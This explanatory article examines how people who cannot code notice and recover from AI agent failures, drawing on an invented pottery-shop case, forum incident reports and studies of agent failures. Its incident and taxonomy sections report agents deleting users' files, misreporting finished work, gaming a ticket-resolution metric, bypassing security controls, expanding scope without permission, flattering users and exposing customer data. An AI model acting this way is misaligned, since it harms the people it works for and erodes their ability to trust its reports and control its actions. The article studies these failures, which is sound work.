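# How People Who Do Not Write Code Diagnose and Recover from AI Agent Failures

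## What is delegated when someone who does not write code uses an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a goal, chooses steps and acts through software tools. It can edit a spreadsheet, publish a website or submit a form itself, whereas a chatbot answers with text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Companies now sell agents to people who have never written a program, promising that they can describe a result in plain language and the agent will work out the files, commands and database settings needed to produce it. When the result is wrong, the cause may lie in those details, which the user cannot inspect. Programmers call this kind of interface a leaky abstraction because it hides a lower layer only until that layer fails.

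Delegation means giving an agent the authority to carry out a task, including many decisions about how to do it. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) lists four properties that set an agent apart from a chatbot. The user and the system divide the decisions between them; the system acts in some environment; it works through many steps, alternating between reasoning and action; and the user needs ways to supervise it, interrupt it and recover from its mistakes. The paper adds that some products sold as "agents" may have none of these properties in full.

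### The loop

In an invented example, the owner of a small pottery shop asks an agent to build a page where customers can book a class and to tidy a folder of old orders. All numbers in the example are also invented.

The agent has two main parts. The model is the language model itself, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a folder. The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory and stopping rules. When the owner sends the request, one round of the loop goes like this:

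1. The harness passes the model the request, with a list of the available tools and what each one does.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request for one action through other software. Here the first call is to list the contents of the orders folder.
3. The harness checks whether its rules allow the action, carries it out and adds the result (412 file names) to the text.
4. The model receives all of this again, now with the result at the end, and produces the next call.

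The loop may run for two hundred rounds. The agent moves files, writes code, runs it, gets an error back and rewrites the code. When the model produces a message with no tool call, the harness treats the task as finished and shows the owner the message that the booking page is live and the folder is in order.

The same model that made every earlier choice also writes that closing message, and nothing in the basic loop compares the message with the folder. A harness can add checks. Replit (2026), which runs an online service for building software, describes a product called Missions in which groups of agents test their work against measurable goals, though these tests cover only what somebody thought to measure.

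The trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. For the shop owner's request, it would run to many pages, mostly file paths and code. Products usually show an extract that is easier to read. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, displays the files it opens, the tools it uses and the choices it makes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. Companies on the larger plans can also send its activity to their security monitoring systems, which a pottery shop does not have.

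A permission is a rule in the harness that sets which tools, folders and accounts the agent may access, and which actions must wait for the user's consent, requested through an approval prompt. Cowork's users choose the folders and tools, and Cowork needs their approval to delete anything. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat And Cowork Into One Unified Assistant* (2026), they can also choose whether Cowork checks with them before every action or only when something needs closer review.

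The distinction between model and harness has practical effects. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes how OpenAI designed the cloud browser in its agent ChatGPT Work to use sites that require a login without revealing the user's credentials to the model. This is possible only because other software operates between the model and the site. A company can also replace the model and leave the rest of the product in place. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds apps from descriptions, announced on its *Blog* on 22 September 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was now available in the product. Cadena 3's *Replit deja de colaborar con Anthropic* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that his company had left Anthropic's models for OpenAI's because of cost, partnership and performance, but it also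 cites an unnamed source who denied that the collaboration had ended. The user's screen can stay the same when the model changes, so a request that worked in August may go differently in October just because a different model is handling it.

### Three uses, sorted by what the user can check

Shome and colleagues sorted 102 products by whether their marketing promises to operate other software, create something, or research and advise. Sorting products by what the user can look at afterwards is more useful for someone who has to find a fault.

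App builders such as Lovable and Replit turn a description into working software. Users who cannot read code can check how the software behaves by pressing its buttons and filling in its forms, but they cannot check the code itself, even where the product displays it. The tasks users can delegate are also getting larger. Replit's Missions, launched on 17 November 2026, accepts goals such as winning a business its first ten paying enterprise customers. The user answers questions about what counts as success and sets a budget and boundaries, but leaves the choice of industry, buyer and problem to the agents. Replit's showcase is a monitoring platform that its agents built in two days within a $3,000 budget. Replit employs engineers who could judge the result, so the example is weak evidence of how a shop owner would fare.

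Desktop agents handle files, and Claude Cowork is the main example. It grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company's marketing and data staff had started using instead of its chat product because it could manage long tasks with many steps. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* describes the product as having the same capability as Claude Code with a simplified experience. On 16 September 2026, the company began merging Cowork into its general assistant, a change it announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*. The rollout started with the Pro and Max plans, and users it has not yet reached still see Cowork as a separate option beside chat.

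When an agent works on files, the user can often judge the result well. A bookkeeper can open the finished spreadsheet and see that a total is wrong. But she cannot easily see that the agent has removed a file, because there is nothing to open and a tidy folder looks much the same with 381 files as with 412.

The third use is operating websites, where product names change so fast that a year-old guide is out of date. OpenAI replaced its browser agent, Operator, with ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025. It has since retired ChatGPT agent too and sends users to ChatGPT Work (Quick Online Tips, *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026*, 2026), which launched on 9 July 2026 (Bonifacic, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, 2026). OpenAI's own browser, Atlas, lasted from October 2025 to 9 August 2026. Its features for controlling a page are now in a Chrome extension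 that can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is already signed in (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*).

A user who watches an agent work on websites sees familiar pages and can follow along without knowing code. But the agent's actions take effect on other people's computers. To learn what happened, the user has to check each site's sent folder, order history or calendar, though some sites keep no such record.

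One product can serve all three uses. Quick Online Tips lists simple web apps, local files and a cloud browser among the things ChatGPT Work handles, and Cowork has its own browser. The pottery shop's owner could therefore realistically give both jobs to one agent in one message, but she would still have different things to check for each job.

### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is a user who cannot read or write the code and system commands the agent uses, regardless of their experience with AI or skill in their own field. A surgeon, a tax lawyer and a teenager can all be non-experts. Researchers often use "novice" to mean something else. For example, the 31 people whom Shome and colleagues observed used chatbots often and were new only to agents.

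Novice programmers differ from people who do not write code. A student in a first programming course can read some code, knows that an error message may point to a line in the program, and intends to improve. Professional programmers can read nearly all of what an agent writes, though they may choose not to.

The term vibe coding comes from a Twitter/X post of 2 February 2025, in which the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described a way of programming where you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading the diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new code), pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and found that this mostly worked. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) examines what people who said they were vibe coding actually did. Sarkar and Drosos collected 35 videos of vibe coding sessions and closely analysed five, which total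 eight and a half hours. The programmers in them scanned the code quickly, tested the app, and sometimes edited by hand. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that expertise was still necessary but had shifted towards judging code quickly, managing what the model had in view, and knowing when to take over. They had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but could not, because none of the videos showed a person with no programming expertise.

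The meaning of "vibe coding" has since broadened. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 publications up to September 2026 and gives two definitions. Under the minimum definition, a person states what they want mainly in natural language, and a language model writes and revises the code in response. The stricter one, closer to Karpathy's, adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. Here, vibe coding means making software by describing it in plain language and judging it mostly by running it, which is close to the stricter definition.

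Karpathy described vibe coding as a choice, and he could have read the diffs. People who do not write code can neither read the diffs nor take over by hand, so vibe coding is the only way they can work. Findings about vibe coding should therefore be applied to non-experts with care, especially since most of the literature is about other people. Siddeeq and colleagues found some account of what vibe coding is in 239 publications. Of these, 33 framed it as development by end users or non-programmers, and only eight of those were peer-reviewed.

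### How many there are

Nobody seems to have published a count of people who use agents but cannot read code. The nearest figure is from the vendor Lovable, whose *A first look at the build economy* (2026) puts 80% of the people building on its platform in "self-identified non-technical roles", with nearly two-thirds from outside the technology industry. The report draws on product data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a user survey from May 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* (2026) points out that no outsider has audited these numbers and that surveys of active users tend to over-represent enthusiasts.

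Another problem with the 80% figure is that people's roles don't show whether they can program. Founders are among Lovable's fastest-growing groups, and many founders can program. Designers often read the code that lays out a web page. Some people in technical jobs cannot program, so the error could run either way, but it is more likely to overstate the share of non-experts than to understate it.

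Counts of projects are easier to find. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Lovable had more than 50 million projects, with about a million new ones each week. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) put the total above 60 million on 12 August, which is reasonably consistent with that rate. *Inside Replit’s New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes software that has to serve "hundreds of millions of projects", but people wrote code by hand on Replit for years before it had an agent. One person can also start many projects and abandon them, so multiplying 60 million by 80% would not give a meaningful number.

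There is even less data on the agents that handle files and websites. The Chrome Web Store shows about 7 million users for OpenAI's extension, according to International Business Times Australia, but not how many let it act on pages or how many can program. A great many non-experts almost certainly use these tools now, but the public figures aren't enough to tell whether there are two million of them or fifty million.

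### What the owner sees and what the agent changes

In the invented pottery shop, the agent has reported that it is done. The owner opens the booking page on her phone, books a class under her own name and gets a thank-you message. She opens the orders folder and finds neat subfolders by year. Both look right, but she has seen only a small part of the agent's work.

| Part of the job | What the owner sees | What the agent changed |
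|---|---|---|
| Booking page | A calendar, a form, a thank-you message | Code files; a database of customers' names and phone numbers; the rules on who can read that database; a connection to an email service |
| Orders folder | Subfolders by year, consistent file names | The names and locations of the files; 31 files deleted as duplicates, after one click on an approval prompt |
| Final report | Two sentences saying that both jobs are done | Nothing |

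She asked for everything in the middle column. She also authorised everything in the right-hand column, in the sense that she gave the agent the means and told it to go ahead, but she decided almost none of it. She never considered who should be able to read the database because she did not know there would be one. The agent also decided what counted as a "duplicate". If two customers with the same surname each ordered a blue bowl in March, it may have wrongly treated their orders as duplicates.

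### Debugging as four tasks

For a programmer, debugging means finding and removing faults in software. For someone who has delegated the software to an agent, it helps to split debugging into four tasks, because a person can be able to do one but not the next.

Suppose two customers of the pottery shop book the last place in the same class. The owner's first task is to notice the failure. Her test could not reveal it because she made only one booking, and the fault appears only when there are two. She finds out when both customers arrive on Saturday, or earlier if she happens to read the list of bookings.

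The next step is to find the cause. The owner sees the same crowded table in each of three possible cases. The page may not check how many places are left. It may check too early, so that two people who have the form open at once can both book. Or the code may do exactly what the agent intended, but the agent took "eight places" to mean eight bookings, however many people each booking includes.

Repairing the software and repairing the damage are separate jobs. New code that prevents the next double booking does not help the customer who has already paid for a seat she cannot have. Repair also does not always require finding the cause. If the harness keeps checkpoints, which are saved states to which files or a project can be returned, the owner can go back to a version that worked without learning what was wrong with the later one, and that may be all she wants for the orders folder.

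The last task is confirming the repair. The owner has to recreate the conditions that caused the problem, in this case two simultaneous bookings for the last place, and check that the second one fails. She also has to check that the change didn't break anything else, such as the confirmation emails. A programmer would write automatic tests for both and rerun them after every later change. The owner has to test by hand, using two phones, or rely on the agent's message that the problem is fixed.

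## What is a leaky abstraction, and where do AI agents have one?

In computing, an abstraction is a simplified picture of something complicated. For example, a disk stores data in scattered places, but the screen shows a folder called "Old orders" with files inside it. People who use the folder can ignore the disk until it starts to fail. The programmer Joel Spolsky named this pattern in his 2002 blog essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, which states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky."

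His main example is the internet, which carries data in small packets. Under IP, the basic method of sending them, packets can get lost, damaged or delivered in the wrong order. TCP, a second method that runs on top of IP, checks what has arrived, gets missing packets sent again and puts everything in order, so an email program can treat the connection as reliable. But if the cable is cut, resending doesn't help and the message never arrives. If the cable leads to an overloaded hub, only some packets get through, so TCP still works but everything is slow. Someone reading email sees only the slowness, and to find the cause she has to know that packets exist and can get lost.

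Spolsky would have liked to teach the programmers he trained only the convenient tools, but people who knew only those had no idea what had happened when something went wrong, or how to recover. He concluded that the only competent way to deal with a leak is to learn how the abstraction works and what it hides. Abstractions, he wrote, "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". His trainees were eventually going to learn the lower layer because it was their job, but someone who bought an agent to avoid that layer doesn't plan to learn it.

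*Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog post published four days later, objects to Spolsky's wording. It argues that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and an idea can't fail. When software has an unwanted effect, either it doesn't match the specification and the software is wrong, or it does match and somebody picked the wrong abstraction. This is a fair correction for TCP, whose specification anyone can look up. It is harder to apply to an agent, because a request to tidy a folder comes with no specification. If the wrong files disappear, the agent may have done the job badly or the folder's owner may have asked for the wrong job, and no document defines "tidy" precisely enough to tell which.

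### Six layers under one request

In the invented pottery shop, six layers separate the owner's wish from what she learns about the outcome: her intent, the agent's interpretation, its plan, its tool calls, the state and permissions of the environment where those calls run, and the final report. She has direct access only to her intent and the report.

Her intent can already be incomplete. She wants customers to be able to cancel a booking, but she has never decided how late they can cancel or whether they get a refund, because she used to settle that on the phone. The booking page has to do something when a customer presses "cancel" an hour before the class, so the agent writes a rule. She finds out when a customer quotes it to her. A better model could not have guessed her policy, because she didn't have one, but it might have asked her.

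When she says "old orders", she does know she means the ones customers have collected. The agent interprets the phrase as orders from before this year and files away the order for a dinner set that a customer paid for in November and is still waiting for. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) recorded a real misreading of this kind in *What It Wants Me To Say*. People working with a spreadsheet of American football finals asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the system wrote code that counted the finals played in New Orleans. The users got a plausible number and could not see the code.

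The plan can fail even if the interpretation is right. To sort orders by year, the agent needs a date for each file. It could open every file and read the order date, but it uses the date the file was last saved, which is quicker. If the owner corrected an address in a 2023 order last spring, that order ends up under 2026. Liu and colleagues call this a wrong heuristic, meaning the model chooses an unsuitable method for a step the user never specified.

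Tool calls have their own grammar. On most command lines a space separates items, so a folder called "Old orders" needs quotation marks, or the computer may treat it as two items. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes approving a fix that the agent had explained in plain language. By the agent's later account, the fault was in the punctuation of the command it ran. It tried to delete one leftover folder but quoted the path badly, and the path was split. The command deleted most of the user's desktop, about 128 GB, without using the Recycle Bin.

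A correct command can still do the wrong thing because of the environment it runs in. Suppose the shop's email service keeps new accounts in a test mode that delivers only to the account holder. The owner books a class under her own name and gets a confirmation, but her customers never get theirs. The way a user has arranged folders can matter too. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a loss of about 240 GB on a user's second drive. The user had redirected the Downloads, Documents and Videos folders to that drive, which had more space, and then asked the agent Codex to move its work there.

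The agent's final report can be true and still leave out what the owner needs to know. The agent reports that "the folder is in order" without mentioning the 31 deleted files, so she doesn't learn of them until she looks for a receipt in June. Agents also sometimes report work as finished when it isn't, which is one reason so many failures go unnoticed.

These forum posts are self-reported, and the people who wrote them were using programming tools, so many of them can probably read code. A bookkeeper's agent works through the same layers, but the bookkeeper has fewer ways to inspect them.

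### Plain language has no fixed meaning

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023) describes natural language as the next step in the history of programming, after binary code, assembly language, and languages such as C, Java and Python, each easier to use than the last. People were arguing about whether that step is wise long before language models existed. According to *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), many computer scientists wanted programming to stay as formal as mathematics because this would push people to think more like computers, while others wanted to bring it closer to how people already think.

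The last step in the historical line differs from the earlier ones. In AppleScript, a language for automating Apple computers, the statement `set word to "Apple"` reads like English, but the language's definition fixes what it does. If the program misbehaves, a programmer can say exactly what that line contributed. An instruction to an AI agent, such as "tidy the folder of old orders", has no definition that fixes what it does.

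Two difficulties follow, and people often confuse them. The first is that the same request can lead to different actions. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) describes models as opaque and non-deterministic, able to give widely different responses to the same query. Some of the variation comes from randomness in how a model picks its words, much of which a company could remove. Some comes from changes between requests, since the harness may pass along a different list of files on Tuesday than it did on Monday, and a company may have changed the model in between.

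That would not reduce the second difficulty, ambiguity. If the model consistently misread "duplicate", the owner would still lose her files.

She therefore has to work out how much to spell out. Liu and colleagues call this problem abstraction matching, a term from earlier work by Sarkar and others. A user who already knows what she wants still has to find, among nearly endless possible sentences, one that the system will reliably turn into a satisfactory action. Its wording and level of detail have to suit what the system can do. Older systems couldn't interpret most sentences, which made mistakes obvious. A language model will do something with almost any sentence, so the boundary between what works and what doesn't is "fuzzy" and harder to learn.

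Their experiment, designed partly to test a remedy, gave 24 people three data analysis tasks in Excel. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, turned each request into Python code, which the system ran, showing the user the result but not the code. One version of the system also translated the code back into plain steps that the user could edit. For the Super Bowl question, the steps were to select the rows where the host city is New Orleans, select the "Winner" column, and count. A user who read them could see the misreading and change the first step to select rows where the winner was the New Orleans Saints. The comparison group got general advice on phrasing requests instead.

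Everyone finished every task, and the two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. The evidence for the remedy is qualitative. People who saw the steps better understood what the system could do and felt more confident steering it. In 55 of the 293 requests the researchers examined, the system produced no code or code that would not run, and the user saw a generic error message. The other kinds of failure produced output that looked like an answer.

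Participants also did better when they departed from ordinary English by borrowing the system's phrasing or adding symbols from programming. One typed "rows where basement not zero" and remarked that it would make little sense spoken aloud.

Codex is now several generations old, and today's agents can inspect a spreadsheet, test their own code and ask questions, so they would probably get the Super Bowl question right. But users still have to decide how much detail to give. The pottery shop's owner no longer has to name columns, but she does have to realise that she should mention the cancellation policy, what "duplicate" means and who can read the customer database.

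### The junction incident

In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files. The press relied on his own account, taken either from the post, which he has since deleted, or from an archived copy. He was a programmer, so the case is weak evidence of how a non-expert would have behaved, but it clearly shows a harmless request going wrong several layers down.

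According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he had given the agent 11 repair jobs on software that he used to analyse historical stock-option data. He told it to work on copies of the relevant files and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror", which was supposed to be a copy of the real files.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but points to another folder on the same computer. Opening it shows the files in that other folder, and deleting those files deletes the originals. The junctions in the mirror pointed to the developer's live work.

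An existing script for building the mirror could not refresh it in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The new script had a safeguard, but reports differ on what it was. Centrum.cz says the script checked for symbolic links, which are similar to junctions, but the check did not catch junctions. TechRadar says the script protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders nested below them. Either way, the script followed the junctions into the live files. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 that were the developer's current work. He had wanted to delete only the other 7,332.

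He did have Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project so they can be restored. But Git keeps this history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that folder too. An index of 7,221 file paths survived, but it did not include the files' contents. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local history like this is no substitute for an independent backup. The agent then discovered the damage and posted a message that began, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

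The developer's intent was clear, and the agent seems to have interpreted it correctly, since it set out to work on a copy. Its final report was also frank. When the existing script wouldn't do the job, the agent changed its plan, and the replacement script contained a faulty safeguard. That fault would have been harmless in an ordinary folder, but the cleanup was disastrous here because parts of the "copy" were the originals.

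Human programmers have made the same mistake. *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked*, a bug report for the 3D graphics program Blender, describes how version 3.2.1 could delete a user's files through a junction when it loaded preferences from an earlier version. The report gives steps for reproducing the fault, so Blender's developers can fix it once for everyone. An agent that writes a new cleanup script for each job can repeat the mistake each time, and fixing Craig's script wouldn't help the next user.

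### Must users learn the layer below?

If Spolsky is right, the pottery shop's owner should learn about file systems, databases and permissions, or accept that she will be stuck when one of them leaks. Sarkar examined nearly the same question for people who program for their own purposes without training, and gives eight reasons why code might still matter to them: the limited abilities of models, control, agency (the feeling of being the one who acts), awareness of what can be automated, explanation, debugging, trust, and what he calls the illusion of informality, meaning that writing good prompts may turn out to be programming.

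Sarkar expects several of these to weaken. For example, other kinds of interface could give users control, and a model could suggest things worth automating. But he doubts that better models alone will replace the trust users have in a spreadsheet's built-in functions. A user who sees that a total comes from the SUM function can rely on it, because the function always works the same way and a company she trusts has checked it.

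His point about limited abilities is a problem for Spolsky's argument. As models improve, people will ask them for harder things, so there will still be failures. Those failures will be difficult ones, and people who struggle with code are unlikely to manage them by reading it. In the junction incident, for example, an introductory programming course would not have taught the owner that a check for symbolic links can miss a junction, and a working developer lost 48,000 files this way.

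Most programmers build good software without ever reading machine code, the numeric instructions a processor carries out, which is another challenge to Spolsky's conclusion. They can ignore machine code because the compiler, which translates their code into those instructions, is very rarely at fault, and because they can nearly always fix a problem by changing their own code. Programmers can't always ignore the lower level, though. In Spolsky's database example, two queries that must return the same result can differ in speed by a factor of thousands. The programmer then has to study how the database carries them out, but she can still fix the problem by rewriting the query.

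So the comparison depends on how often a non-expert can fix a failure by rewording the request. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is mildly encouraging, since all 24 participants completed their tasks without seeing any code. But the tasks were small, some participants had considerable programming experience, and everyone could judge the resulting column by looking at it. Better evidence would come from a large sample of jobs that non-experts delegate in ordinary life. Programmers would trace each failure to the layer where it arose and record whether rewording alone had fixed it. If it nearly always had, the owner could treat her agent's code as programmers treat machine code.

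Unlike a network cable, an agent can also explain its own lower layers. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reproduces the message a user received after the coding agent Antigravity had wiped a hard drive. Between apologies, the message advises the user to turn the computer off at once, because Windows keeps writing temporary files that can overwrite the deleted ones, and to check from a phone whether OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, has copies. Someone who had never heard of a disk sector would need this advice and could follow it. On this view, users don't have to learn the lower layer in advance, because the agent can explain the relevant part when it leaks.

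However, the user cannot check the agent's explanation. Sarkar warned in 2023 that models asked to explain code are prone to invent things, because they produce likely text rather than verified statements. Models have improved a lot since then, but the Cursor user still could not verify the agent's claim that a misplaced quotation mark had emptied the desktop. Researchers could compare such explanations with the traces to see how many are correct. They would also need to test whether non-experts notice false ones, though this would hardly matter if the explanations were nearly always right.

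Containing the damage requires the least understanding. Hundreds of millions of people use email without knowing what a packet is, because TCP software resends the lost ones. The Cursor user had backups, which are useful even to someone who doesn't know how to quote a file path. The developer in the junction incident admitted that he had not been using GitHub, a service that stores copies of projects online, as he should have. According to TechRadar, the Reddit commenters complained mainly about this missing remote copy. Centrum.cz notes that Claude Code, like Cowork, also lets users limit its tools and folders.

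Containment only partly spares the owner the learning that Spolsky says leaky abstractions require, because she still has to know to keep a backup where the agent can't reach it. But she could learn that in ten minutes, whereas she might never finish learning how file systems work. A folder limit can also be less secure than it looks if the software enforcing it checks a folder's name but not the location it links to. And a backup can't undo some kinds of harm, such as sending an email or revealing a customer's phone number to a stranger.

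A direct test would randomly assign non-experts either to lessons on files, permissions and backups or to an agent that automatically saves copies on another machine. The experimenters would plant one leak in each of the six layers and compare what each group lost. Automatic copies would probably protect people better than lessons would from bad tool calls and surprises in the environment. They would help little with a cancellation policy that the owner never chose, because no earlier version of the booking page has the right policy.

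## What goes wrong when people delegate to agents?

The junction incident and the forum posts are single cases that people heard about because the losses were spectacular. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users complain about more generally, using 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers looked for what they call agentic delegation failures, cases where an agent acting for someone departs from that person's expectations of how to do the job, even if the job ends well. An agent that tidies the orders folder perfectly but also rearranges the tax folder has failed in this sense. The researchers left out service outages, general complaints and cases where the model wasn't good enough at the task. The last exclusion removes a lot, since Siddeeq and colleagues found that publications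 on vibe coding reported incorrect output more often than any other failure. The figures from Reddit therefore describe how agents behave on the job, and provide little evidence about whether the software they build works.

One researcher read posts from each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, and the team built its first categories from those 120 posts. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, then searched larger samples for missing categories, which led to six more, for a total of 23. The same model labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the collection. Two researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. Measured against their labels, the model was right about 95% of the time when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

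### The seven groups

The taxonomy's name, MANDATE, takes one letter from each of its seven groups, with the N coming from "norm".

| Group | Share of instances | Categories in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Unbounded or idle execution (15.4%), resource inefficiency (9.1%), premature termination (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Instruction violation (13.0%), execution deviation (11.5%), planning failure (1.8%), environment adaptation failure (0.5%) |
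| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Execution (10.3%), environment (3.2%), tooling (3.1%), reference (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Unsanctioned scope expansion (7.5%), under-escalation (4.2%), security circumvention (1.3%), over-escalation (1.2%), role boundary violation (0.8%), unsanctioned delegation (0.6%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Confidence miscalibration (3.6%), agreement bias (1.4%), over-positivity toward the user (1.3%), self-evaluation bias (0.5%) |
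| Exposure of information | 2.5% | One category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | One category |

The largest group of problems concerns when to stop and how many resources to use. In unbounded or idle execution, the agent keeps running without making progress. One Cursor user reported that the agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In resource inefficiency, the agent makes progress but uses more resources than it needs. For example, one agent sent 50 items to a language model one at a time when a simple lookup would have worked. In premature termination, the agent returns unfinished work. A user who can't read code can see that an agent is still running, but can't tell a slow job from one that will never finish.

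Adherence failures are departures from a procedure. In an instruction violation, the agent breaks an explicit rule, such as "ask before editing". In an execution deviation, it departs from a plan the user has accepted. One user complained that the agent quietly did something else after they had approved a plan. A planning failure is a fault in the plan itself. For example, one agent kept proposing a new email service for a project that already had one. In an environment adaptation failure, the agent keeps following a plan after circumstances have changed. People who do not code know what they told the agent, so they are well placed to recognise a broken instruction if its effects are visible, but they are much less able to tell whether the agent followed a particular step of a technical plan.

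Misrepresentation means that the agent gives a false account of its own actions, the state of the files and services around it, the tools it has or the sources it cites. One user's agent reported on 15 files, but the user found that it had never updated one of them. Another agent told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it had a connection to Gmail. For the pottery shop's owner, false accounts of the agent's own actions are the worst kind, because most of what she knows about the job comes from the agent's final report.

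The autonomy group covers agents that misjudge how much authority they have. They take on extra work, bypass a security control that is in their way, or hand tasks to other agents with more access than the user allowed. One user wanted only advice on a document, but the agent began rewriting sections. The group also includes under-escalation, where an agent takes a serious or hard-to-undo step without asking, and over-escalation, where it asks even though the user has already said to go ahead. There were 276 instances of under-escalation and 81 of over-escalation.

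Social norm violations occur in how the agent talks. It may sound more certain than the evidence supports, agree with a user who is wrong, flatter the user, or overrate its own work. Information exposure is rarer and more alarming. One person received a reply from an agent that contained real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. In deceptive optimization, the agent meets a metric without achieving its purpose. One company judged its agent by how quickly it resolved support tickets, then found that it was marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix.

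### Why these shares are not failure rates

Unbounded or idle execution accounts for 15.4% of the instances, but this is not the share of jobs in which agents get stuck. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of jobs these people delegated, including the ones that went well, and Reddit has no record of that. Someone who delegates forty jobs and loses an afternoon to one of them may post only about that one. People also can't report failures they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues therefore use the posts to identify kinds of failure, not to estimate how common each kind is.

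The choice of communities also affects each category's share. Stuck agents and wasted resources came up most in two communities for people who run models on their own computers, where smaller models and limited hardware may cause more stalls. Communities for three products used mainly for coding (Claude, Cursor and GitHub Copilot) supplied 3,220 of the 4,367 posts that described a failure, or 74%. The researchers looked for similar communities about research, writing and office work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and little activity. The categories might rank quite differently in posts from bookkeepers.

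The same researchers also ran a survey and compared the order of the 23 categories on Reddit with their order by how many participants had experienced each one. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was 0.031, so the two orders were almost unrelated. Flattery and excessive apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, yet 13 of the 16 participants who rated that category had experienced it. The survey figures aren't failure rates either, because they show how many people have ever experienced a failure, not how often.

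### How complaints changed over 18 months

Between January 2025 and June 2026, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of the Reddit instances to 20.7%, while the share of termination and resource failures grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so people gave them larger jobs, which could waste more time and money. This is plausible, but because the shares must add up to 100%, the share of adherence failures could also have fallen just because people complained more about other problems, such as bills and usage limits.

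In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, recorded from September 2024 to April 2026. They found 16,118 episodes of misalignment, counting only those in which the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27.0% and misreported its own work in 22.6%. An episode could belong to more than one type.

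In these logs, misalignment became less frequent overall, but violated constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of what remained. On Reddit, by contrast, ignored instructions made up a shrinking share of complaints. The difference may partly be because Tang and colleagues had no category for wasted time or money, so the complaints that grew on Reddit could not reduce the share of the others. Developers may also close the window when an agent gets stuck, which leaves no objection in the log. The Reddit trend is therefore not enough to conclude that ignored instructions are becoming less of a problem.

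In about 90% of the logged episodes, the developer wasted effort or lost trust, but the failure did no irreversible damage to a system. Disasters like the junction incident are unusual, at least among developers who keep such logs.

### What users remember, and what they recognise

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, most of whom used agents daily. Each participant first described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then read a definition and a short scenario for each of five of the 23 categories. GPT-5.1 had written the scenarios from Reddit reports. For each category, participants said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and what they did or would do about it. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

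Without prompting, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read the scenarios, every category was reported by at least one of them. Nobody had mentioned flattery unprompted, but 81% of those who later read about it said it had happened to them. The researchers conclude that people's memories are not a reliable record of what they have experienced.

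They may overstate this a little. The opening question asked about one occasion, and 36 anecdotes spread over 23 categories would probably leave a few empty even if everyone had a perfect memory. Scenarios can also lead people to count experiences that are only loosely similar. Still, the flattery result is hard to explain in these ways. So a support team or researcher who asks an open question such as "has anything gone wrong?" will miss failures that a concrete example would bring to mind.

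Across the 23 categories, participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation, rho = −0.61), which matters most for people who can't inspect an agent's work. They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness and exposing information 4.14, but misstating which tools are available only 1.83. A user can read an agent's false claim that it has no email access, but she may see no sign that it has switched off a safeguard.

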